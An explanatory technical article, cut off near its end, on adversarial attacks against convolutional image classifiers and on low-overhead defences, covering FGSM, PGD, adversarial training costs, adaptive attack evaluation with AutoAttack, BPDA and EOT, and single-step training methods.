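# Low-overhead adversarial defences for convolutional image classifiers, and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy

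## Adversarial examples, the standard defence and what it costs

A convolutional neural network is a program that sorts images into classes, such as cats and trucks. Its early layers slide small grids of numbers (filters) over the image and respond to edges and textures. Later layers combine those responses, and the last one gives a score for each class. An attacker can make the network misclassify an image by making small, carefully chosen changes to its pixels, even though a person still sees the same picture. The altered image is called an adversarial example. The most dependable defence, adversarial training, includes such images during training, but this takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, so researchers keep proposing defences that need less.

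### The classifier and the attacker's budget

Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.105 when the probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. A forward pass runs an image through the layers and computes the loss. A backward pass then works back from the loss to compute its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight in the network. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, one minibatch of perhaps 128 images at a time.

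The backward pass can continue past the first layer to the pixels, where it gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL. This gradient measures how the loss would change with each pixel if the weights were held fixed. Ordinary training rarely requires it, but it is most of what an attacker needs to construct an adversarial example.

The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes adversarial examples as inputs that resemble the original but change the model's prediction. For experiments, researchers define the allowed change more precisely by setting a perturbation budget, ε, and letting the attacker move each colour value of each pixel by at most ε in either direction. (In notation, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of all the changes.) On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, ε is often 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial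 Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies this kind of limit on the grounds that an 8-bit image already discards any detail finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to smaller changes.

The perturbation budget is a research convention, and real attackers need not stay within it. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and did not use gradients.

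Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) measured 95.01% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an undefended network, and 0.00% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, so the two should be reported together. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty, all with the same perturbation budget. All three attacks were white-box, so the attacker knew the network and its weights. Every such figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower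 it.

### One gradient step, and many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attack raises each colour value by ε if that increases the loss and lowers it by ε otherwise. It uses the gradient's sign but not its size.

A classifier for four-pixel greyscale images illustrates the arithmetic. It computes a score s = w·x + 0.4, where x contains the pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and labels the image "cat" when s is positive. In this example, the image shows a cat and ε is 8/255.

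| Pixel (0–255) | Scaled value | Weight w | Input gradient | Step | New pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 0.4 | 2 | −0.90 | −8 | 94 |
| 51 | 0.2 | −3 | +1.35 | +8 | 59 |
| 204 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.45 | −8 | 196 |
| 153 | 0.6 | −2 | +0.90 | +8 | 161 |

The score starts at 0.2, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 0.55 for "cat", giving a loss of 0.60. Each pixel's step lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight, so the total drop is 8/255 × (2 + 3 + 1 + 2), or 0.25. The new score is −0.05, so the probability falls to 0.49, the loss rises to 0.72, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

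With only four pixels, the weights must be large for this to work. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so an average weight of 0.0026 produces the same drop. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples in general by arguing that the limit on each change stays fixed while the sum of the changes grows with the number of inputs.

It also explains why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, since random changes mostly cancel in the sum. On handwritten digits, with ε at 0.25, their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or higher, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

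For a linear classifier like the one in the table, FGSM finds the worst possible image within the budget. A deep network bends, so the gradient at the original image can be a bad guide to what happens eight levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and looking again after each one:

1. Start from a random perturbation δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
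2. Run a forward and a backward pass on x + δ to get the input gradient.
3. Add α · sign(∇ₓL) to δ, where α is a small step size.
4. Clip δ back to the range from −ε to ε, and clip x + δ to valid pixel values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K steps in all.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with K = 7, α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. To test how much the random start matters, they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around a single image. The runs ended at many different perturbations with nearly the same loss, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This holds up reasonably well as a rule of thumb, but it is not a reliable guarantee. Their own digit classifier's accuracy fell from 93.2% against 40 PGD steps from one start to 89.3% against 100 steps from twenty starts.

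### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation that most increases the network's loss on a given image, and the defender solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, and PGD only estimates it from below. A low loss under PGD therefore guarantees robustness only if PGD's estimate is close to the true maximum.

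For each minibatch, the training loop runs K steps of PGD against the current weights, computes the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels, updates the weights and discards the perturbations. When it returns to the same images, it computes new perturbations instead of reusing stored ones, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer fool the network.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, gives some theoretical support for updating the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary data. It shows that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Its assumptions don't hold in practice, because the functions real networks compute have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily anyway.

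Network size matters more in PGD training than in ordinary training. Small networks that classified unaltered images well after ordinary training gave the same answer for every image after PGD training. For CIFAR-10 the team therefore also used a network with layers ten times as wide. NIST lists adversarial training as one of three resilient classes of defence, along with randomized smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of an image) and formal verification. It warns of added computation and lower accuracy on clean images.

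### Counting passes

A convenient unit of training compute is one forward and backward pass over a minibatch. Plain training needs one unit per weight update. Training on single-step examples needs two, one for the attack and one for the update. Shafahi and colleagues count K + 1 units for training with K-step PGD, so the seven-step recipe needs 8. They estimate that an ImageNet model another group trained against a 30-step attack took 31 times as much compute as plain training. The total for a run is the units per update multiplied by the number of updates, so a method that needs more compute per update can offset some of it by needing fewer epochs (passes through the training set).

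The measured overhead is usually lower than this count. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for plain training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD, a ratio of 6.9 rather than the counted 8. This is mainly because loading images, cropping and flipping them, and updating the weights happen once per minibatch, however many attack steps there are. The attack steps can also skip part of the backward pass, because they don't need the gradients of the weights.

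Training time can be modelled as a fixed part F plus a part P for each pass. In the same team's CIFAR-100 runs, plain training (one pass) took 811 minutes and seven-step training (eight passes) took 5,157, which gives P = 621 and F = 190. For two-step training (three passes), the model predicts 190 + 3 × 621 = 2,053 minutes, which matches the measured time.

The fixed part of an epoch's running time can be much larger. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, timed a plain epoch at 19.25 seconds and an epoch with 20-step PGD at 123.85 seconds. The PGD epoch took 6.4 times as long, though it needed 21 times as many passes through the network. By the same model, almost three quarters of the plain epoch was fixed time. That is plausible for tiny images on a fast graphics card, where the processor probably spends much of its time waiting for data.

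Savings can shrink for similar reasons. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, a 2026 paper on language models, compares the reduction in counted operations with the reduction in measured running time. On one model the two agreed to within half a percentage point. On a larger model, running time fell by only 12.7%, less than the operation count implied, which the paper attributes to the overhead of launching GPU operations, synchronising them and transferring data in memory.

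Training-time ratios can also be much larger than the pass count when they cover training to convergence. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports a ratio close to 100. The pass count is a good guide to how a method scales, but it doesn't reliably predict training time.

### What else a defence can cost

Training time is the overhead that most papers report. A buyer should ask about four more.

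| Cost | How to measure it | How a comparison can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | GPU seconds for the full run on a named card, tuning included | Uses a slow baseline, or gives only the ratio to PGD training |
| Inference time | Latency on the target device at the batch size in service | Quotes throughput on large batches, or omits preprocessing |
| Memory | Peak memory, separately for training and use | Tests only small images and small datasets |
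| Extra data | Number of images, plus the work of making and training on them | Sets the result beside a baseline without the data |
| Testing | Passes per test image, plus expert time | Uses few attack steps and no restarts |

The choice of baseline is the main reason claims about training time can mislead. *TASER* (2026) describes a smoothness term that can be added to almost any training loss. The term multiplied the time of standard training by 2.45 but that of adversarial training by only 1.17 to 1.27. These figures are consistent, because an extra 1.45 units of time more than doubles a run that takes 1 unit but adds only 18% to one that takes 8. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cuts CIFAR-100 training from 36.63 minutes with full PGD training to 15.95 minutes, but that comparison doesn't show how much longer the method takes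 than training with no defence.

Timing a new defence against an old baseline can show a large speed-up that the defence did not produce. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran seven-step PGD training in 69 minutes with a modern learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. The original figure, for a different network, was 4,966 minutes.

Tuning is also easy to leave out of the compute total. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, object that several fast methods need new settings for each dataset and network. Ten trial runs of a two-pass method use 20 units of compute, more than twice as much as one seven-step PGD run of the same length.

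Adversarial training adds no computation at inference if the network stays the same size. Often the network is made larger, however, and making a convolutional layer ten times as wide on both its input and output sides multiplies its arithmetic by about a hundred for every image. Defences that process the input or take a vote among several networks add computation at inference by design. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, describe their computational overhead as negligible, but the main saving they report is in training operations. Their best model passes every image through 100 rounds of bilateral filtering, a kind of smoothing that preserves edges, before classifying it. The filtering may take little time compared with running a very large network on a server. On a small device, the overhead can only be determined by timing inference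 after a few warm-up runs, with one image at a time if that is how images arrive.

PGD adds training time but hardly any memory, because its steps run one after another and reuse the same memory. Some faster methods save time by using more memory. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods under one recipe and recorded peak memory for each. FGSM-PGI, a single-step method that starts each attack from what it learned in earlier ones, needed 2.54 GB on CIFAR-10, against 1.39 GB for basic FGSM training. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and more of them, it needed 18.57 GB against 4.56 GB, so results from CIFAR-10 alone would understate the problem.

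Pan and Yao also banned outside data, since leading entries on public leaderboards now train on hundreds of millions of generated images, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Using generated images adds the work of training or obtaining a generator, running it and training on its output. Any gain from the extra images is also little evidence of how well the defence itself works.

A defence that trains in minutes can take longer to test than to train. Wong and colleagues evaluated their CIFAR-10 models with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts. Over 10,000 test images, that is up to five million image passes, equivalent to 100 epochs of plain training. Designing an adaptive attack, one aimed at that particular defence, can add days.

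Which of these overheads matters depends on who bears them. The maker of a phone or a camera trains a network once and copies it to perhaps a million devices, so even eight times the training compute adds very little per device. Inference runs on every device, using battery power and with limited time. A camera that handles 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each. If the network takes 25 milliseconds, a defence that adds 40% raises that to 35, and the camera drops frames.

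A small laboratory is in the opposite position, with little computing power for training but time to spare when classifying. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier teams used 53 and 128 graphics cards to train robust ImageNet models, far more than a group with one workstation has. But if that group classifies 5,000 scans a week at 10 milliseconds a pass, a defence that needs ten passes per scan takes less than ten minutes of computing a week.

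## Testing a cheap defence with attacks designed against it

An undefended CIFAR-10 network has about 0% accuracy under PGD. A low-overhead defence that raises this to 50% sometimes does make the network more robust, but in many published cases the defence had only stopped PGD from working, and a different attack with the same budget brought accuracy back down to nearly zero. When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack failed to find one, and the accuracy figure doesn't show which. Evaluators can find out in four steps: decide what the attacker knows, run a standard set of attacks, check the results for signs of a poor search, and design an attack on the defence itself.

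### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box (full) access has the network's architecture and weights and the defence's code, and can compute any gradient. An attacker with query access can only submit images and see the outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the predicted label. An attacker with neither can try a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute network on similar data and attacking it in the hope that the same images fool the real one.

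A low-overhead defence should by default be tested against an attacker with full access to the network. A company that copies one network to a million phones has to expect that somebody will extract the weights from one of them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) gave the attacker everything except the random numbers that a randomised defence draws while classifying, and the attacker knew the distribution of those numbers. They argue that any credible test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and the training algorithm and submit queries. They also see no point in limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps, because a defence does not become more robust by making each attack take ten seconds instead of one.

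Transfer attacks are easy to run, but surviving them is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't refute a claimed robust accuracy below roughly 50%.

### The standard attack

Most researchers now start with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced it, traced many inflated scores to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss.

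The trouble with cross-entropy is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 12, 9 and 4, and the correct class has the 12. The softmax function, which converts scores to probabilities, gives 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003. If z stands for the scores and p for the probabilities, the gradient that PGD follows is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i ∇ₓz_i

where y is the correct class and the sum runs over the wrong ones. Now multiply every score by 100. The network makes the same decision on every image as before, but the runner-up's probability is now about e^−300, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, every term vanishes, and PGD has nothing to follow.

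Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tested a published CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was still 79.12% after 100 PGD steps with cross-entropy, but fell to 40.12% after the same number of steps when they rescaled the network's scores before each one. Researchers call this gradient masking, in which the network or the defence hides or distorts the gradients that an attack follows without removing the adversarial examples.

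Croce and Hein fix this with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image, DLR is the correct class's lead over the runner-up divided by its lead over the third class, with a minus sign in front. In the example, it is −3/8 both before and after the scores are multiplied by 100, so scaling the scores no longer makes the gradient vanish. Their version of PGD, APGD, also sets its own step size, starting at 2ε and checking its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far.

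| Part of AutoAttack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss on the correct class | 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches a chosen wrong class | 100 steps for each of 9 classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help, using scores but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

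Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with these settings on 49 published models without random components. For all but one model, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One network had a robust accuracy of 89.48% against APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% against APGD with the DLR loss, which is a good reason never to rely on a single attack.

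Low-overhead forms of adversarial training kept most of their reported robustness in this test. Robust accuracy fell from a reported 46.06% to 43.21% for the single-step method of Wong and colleagues, and from 46.19% to 41.47% for the method of Shafahi and colleagues. It fell by a similar amount for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it can miss weak defences. Three of its four attacks need gradients, so a rounding step, whose gradient is zero, disables them and leaves only Square Attack. Someone could therefore add a rounding layer to a network on which Square Attack does poorly and get a good AutoAttack score for a defence that an informed attacker would break easily.

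Attacks on randomised defences may need to average over several random draws. Croce and Hein tested nine such defences and found every reported robustness figure too high, seven of them by more than 10 points. They averaged over 20 draws for three of the models and attacked the other six without averaging, because randomness had little influence on them. The software doesn't switch to averaging automatically. It prints a warning that is easy to miss, and its randomised mode contains only gradient attacks, which gradient masking can defeat.

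### Signs that an attack searched badly

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can spoil gradients. A step such as rounding has no useful gradient, and unstable arithmetic can have the same effect. Randomness makes the gradient differ from one run to the next. A defence that feeds its output back into itself many times behaves like an extremely deep network, in which gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. The symptoms are similar in all three cases:

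- **A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** The longer search should do at least as well, so a better result for FGSM than for PGD suggests that PGD is getting stuck.
- **A query or transfer attack beats a white-box attack.** The white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- **A huge budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero.** With ε at 255/255 the attacker can replace the image with any other picture, so no classifier should survive.
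- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
- **A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.** Accuracy should fall noticeably as ε grows.

Designers sometimes publish evidence that their own attack was too weak but don't act on it. One team reported 80% robust accuracy for an input encoding under its own white-box attack, but only 67% against adversarial examples transferred from another network. Athalye and colleagues' attack reduced the encoding's robust accuracy to 30%.

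Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built one of these checks into AutoAttack, which now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. The checks on large budgets and on FGSM also take little compute, since a few hundred images are enough to show a gross failure. Passing them all is still weak evidence, since the list may not cover every case of masking, as Athalye and colleagues caution.

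### When a step has no gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, gets an attack past steps such as rounding:

1. Find the step that blocks the gradient and choose a smooth function with similar outputs as a stand-in. If the step returns almost the same image that it received, the identity function (output equals input, slope 1) will often do.
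2. Run the forward pass through the real defence, including the blocking step.
3. On the backward pass, use the slope of the stand-in where the real step has none.
4. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient and return to step 2.

A classifier with a one-pixel input illustrates this. The defence rounds the pixel's value, from 0 to 255, to the nearest 10. The classifier computes a score s = 0.1 × (rounded value − 97) and outputs "cat" if s is positive. The image shows a cat, and its pixel has a value of 100. The attacker can change that value by at most 8 levels in total, in steps of 2.

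| Pixel | After rounding | Score | Loss | True gradient | Gradient with stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.043 |
| 98 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.043 |
| 96 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0 | −0.043 |
| 94 | 90 | −0.7 | 1.10 | 0 | −0.067 |

Moving the pixel from 100 to 99 or 101 changes nothing, because both values round back to 100. The true gradient is therefore zero, and a gradient attack that starts at 100 stays there, even with a budget of 255. The stand-in gives a gradient of −0.043, so darkening the pixel should increase the loss. After two steps the pixel still rounds to 100. The third step reaches 94, which rounds to 90, and the classifier mislabels the image.

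The real rounding has to stay in the forward pass. Without it, the attacker would compute a score of −0.1 at 96 and stop there, although the actual classifier rounds 96 up to 100 and still outputs "cat". Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both passes made attacks many times less effective, and useless against one defence. Even when applied correctly, BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong.

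Random sampling also works better than a gradient attack against this toy defence, which is one of the signs listed above. A random pixel value between 92 and 108 falls below 95, and so fools the classifier, about 19% of the time, while an attack that follows the true gradient from 100 never succeeds.

### When the defence is random

A randomised defence might resize the image by a random amount or switch off random parts of the network. The gradient from one run is then a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces it with an average:

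∇ₓ E[L] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓL(f_r(x), y), over n random draws r

At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defence n times on the same image with fresh random numbers, averages the gradients from the n runs, and updates the image according to the sign of the average.

Suppose one pixel's gradient is +0.4 in 60% of draws and −0.2 in the other 40%. The average is +0.16, so the attacker should make the pixel brighter, but a single draw points the wrong way 40% of the time. The average of 20 draws points the wrong way less than 1% of the time but takes 20 times as much computing. With 100 steps on each of 10,000 test images, the attack needs 20 million image passes, the same number as 400 epochs of plain training on CIFAR-10.

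Fewer draws can be enough. Athalye and colleagues used ten against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some of a network's internal outputs to zero. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step gradient attack. Averaging the gradients over ten draws reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Some randomised defences vary so little that ordinary PGD breaks them if it runs for long enough, so it makes sense to try PGD before EOT, which needs more computation per step.

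Some defences need to be tested with both techniques. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one input-reconstruction defence to 35% with BPDA alone, and to 15% when they also averaged over 40 draws.

The tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack when a classifier's answers vary. Stochastic activation pruning's accuracy was still below 10% under a strict rule that counts an attack as successful only if the classifier errs ten times out of ten. Counting any single error can be too lenient. A randomised classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture until it failed.

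### Designing the attack

BPDA and EOT are standard tools, but a tester still has to work out which part of a defence to target with them. Tramèr and colleagues did this for thirteen defences and recorded how they arrived at each attack. They kept the attacks as close as possible to plain gradient descent and added complications only when something simpler had failed.

One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the loss consists of small flat areas with jumps between them, and the gradient in one area gives no useful information about the next. The designers had run attacks of 20 to 40 steps without restarts. Tramèr and colleagues tried 400 steps and saw the loss swing up and down instead of climbing, which suggested that they needed to estimate the gradient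 over a wider area. They then averaged gradients from 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This attack reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network using the defence from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

AutoAttack would have exposed much of this, but not all. On another k-winners-take-all network, it reduced robust accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.40% by giving Square Attack 30 random starts instead of one.

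An attack can fail because its loss is badly chosen, even when the gradients are fine. Another of the thirteen defences used a separate adversarially trained detector for each class and gave each image the class whose detector scored highest. Its designers tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. That score can rise without bringing the image any closer to being misclassified, for instance if all the scores rise together. Tramèr and colleagues, who had initially expected this defence to hold, picked one wrong class at a time and raised its score relative to the highest one. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered images, this attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, lower than ordinary PGD training achieves.

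They stopped at 37% because running 200 steps with ten restarts gained only about one more point, and because nothing in the design suggested masked gradients. Stopping there was a judgement, and someone may still find a better attack.

Programming errors in an attack can also distort an evaluation. In one evaluation, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% of the time with another common loss, although the two losses usually give success rates within a few percentage points of each other. Tramèr and colleagues found in the code that the designers had left the sign operation out of their PGD implementation.

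Many low-overhead defences are additions to adversarial training, so the right baseline for them is adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than this baseline. This is probably because the addition weakens the attack used during training, so the network never learns to resist a strong one.

### How many defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on spoiled gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The two that held up were both forms of adversarial training: PGD training, and a scheme that needed less compute but had a claimed robust accuracy of only 16% at about half the usual perturbation budget.

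By 2020, designers tested nearly every new defence with their own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences and still reduced the accuracy of every one, though not always to zero. They found that designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an earlier study in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten out of ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The paper still counts adversarial training as robust in practice, though with lower clean accuracy. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that later analysis showed over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective.

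These counts don't measure how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrate different ideas, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. The ICLR set is better evidence because it covers nearly all the defences making this kind of claim at one conference. Seven of the nine failed, so a buyer should assume a new low-overhead defence is broken until someone competent has tried to break it and failed. The defender also has the greater burden, because one working attack is enough to break a defence.

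### What RobustBench ranks

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. Its maintainers run the standard test themselves. The main rankings cover CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255 and ImageNet at ε = 4/255. Each entry also lists clean accuracy and network architecture.

The ranking does not account for overhead. Notes under the entries mention aims such as fast training or small size, but a network that trained in minutes is ranked directly against one many times larger. For someone choosing a low-overhead defence, the useful comparison is between entries with the same architecture.

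Croce and colleagues also exclude defences that have generally zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop while classifying. They do this because no standard attack works reliably on all of these defences, which often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Many low-overhead input defences fall into one of these groups, so their absence from the leaderboard is not evidence for or against them.

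The column for extra training data can also mislead. In 2021 the third-placed CIFAR-10 model had trained on a million synthetic images, yet its entry was marked as using no extra data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that the quality of synthetic images has a large effect on robust accuracy. Researchers usually measure quality by how closely the statistics of the generated images match those of real ones. A generator that closely imitates CIFAR-10 may therefore improve robust accuracy more on CIFAR-10's test images than on photographs from elsewhere. A buyer can check this by attacking the network on images from the intended use.

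Others object to the attack itself. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questioned the benchmark soon after it became popular. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats two criticisms from that period, that AutoAttack changes images enough to make them easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The resolution problem seems more serious for a buyer, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny. Easy detection helps only if the system includes a detector, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it too. When *Beyond Accuracy* compared AutoAttack with a milder test, the overall conclusions were the same for nearly all training methods and architectures.

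### What testing costs

The targeted attacks are the slow part of a standard test because they repeat the search for each wrong class. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes a faster, untargeted alternative. The attack starts with cross-entropy, which gives strong gradients early on, then switches to DLR. It also takes a few preliminary steps that push the image away from an unpromising class.

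On one wide network for CIFAR-10, using a single H100 graphics card, the results were:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Untargeted APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Improved untargeted APGD | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The improved attack came within 0.15 points of the targeted one in a seventh of the time. The gap was usually no larger on the other networks in the study, and the largest was 0.70 points, on a dataset of house numbers. This makes the improved attack a sensible choice while a defence is still changing, with the full set of attacks kept for the final version. However, all these networks were already known to be robust, so the results don't show how well the improved attack would work against defences that mask gradients.

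The expert time needed for adaptive attacks is harder to reduce. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate these attacks, because no single strategy worked on all thirteen defences they studied. *AutoAdvExBench* tests how well language models can carry out such attacks. It gives an agent (a language model that can write and run code) a paper about a defence and the defence's implementation. The agent then has to produce images that defeat the defence.

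Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of real defences from 46 papers, and added 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises. Most of the published code they tried would not run even after a few hours of work, which makes it hard for buyers to test a defence before adopting it.

In the final version of the study, Carlini and colleagues report that their best ensemble of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Success on the exercises did not predict success on the real defences well. Claude Opus 4 broke only slightly more of the exercises than Claude Sonnet 3.5 (79% against 75%), but more than twice as many of the real defences (30% against 13%).

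The models might have seen published attacks on some of these defences in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much in the early experiments. Language models have become much better at long programming tasks since then, so 37% is probably too low for current agents. An agent is already worth running as a first screen because a successful attack is easy to verify by classifying the images it produces, but a person still has to try if the agent fails.

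## Adversarial training with one attack step

Cutting the training attack from seven steps to one reduces each weight update from eight forward-backward passes to two. For years, single-step training seemed not to work. When Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on plain FGSM examples, it reached 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting. Single-step training became usable after researchers changed where the step starts, how long it is and whether the result is clipped.

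### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues removed the separate attack pass altogether. The backward pass that computes the weight gradients can continue to the pixels at little extra cost, so the same pass can serve both the weight update and the attack. Since one pass gives only one attack step, they train on the same minibatch m times in a row. Each of these replays works as follows:

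1. Run a forward and a backward pass on x + δ to get the weight gradients and the input gradient.
2. Update the weights.
3. Add ε · sign(∇ₓL) to δ and clip δ to the range from −ε to ε.

Each minibatch starts with the perturbation δ left over from the previous one. The method trains on each minibatch m times, so it makes only 1/m as many passes through the data to keep the number of weight updates the same as in plain training. Each attack step is as large as the whole perturbation budget, which makes sense because each image gets only a few steps before the minibatch changes.

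Replaying each minibatch more times makes the attack stronger, but the network sees fewer different minibatches. On CIFAR-10, two replays gave 91.45% clean accuracy and 33.41% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ten restarts. Eight replays gave 85.96% and 46.33%, while seven-step PGD training gave 87.25% and 45.53% but took about seven times as long. Both accuracies were lower with ten replays than with eight.

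This advantage depended on the training schedule. Wong and colleagues applied their faster recipe, in which the learning rate rises and then falls once, to every method and measured how long each took to reach 45% robust accuracy:

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, eight replays | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| FGSM with a random start | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

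The number of passes explains these times well. PGD needs 10 epochs of 8 passes each, or 80 in total, while FGSM needs 15 epochs of 2, or 30. Free adversarial training adds no extra passes to each update, but it needed 80 epochs of 1 pass, so it saved none over PGD.

### A random start

The FGSM variant in the table, usually called FGSM-RS, spends two passes on each minibatch:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
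2. Run a forward and a backward pass on x + δ to get the input gradient.
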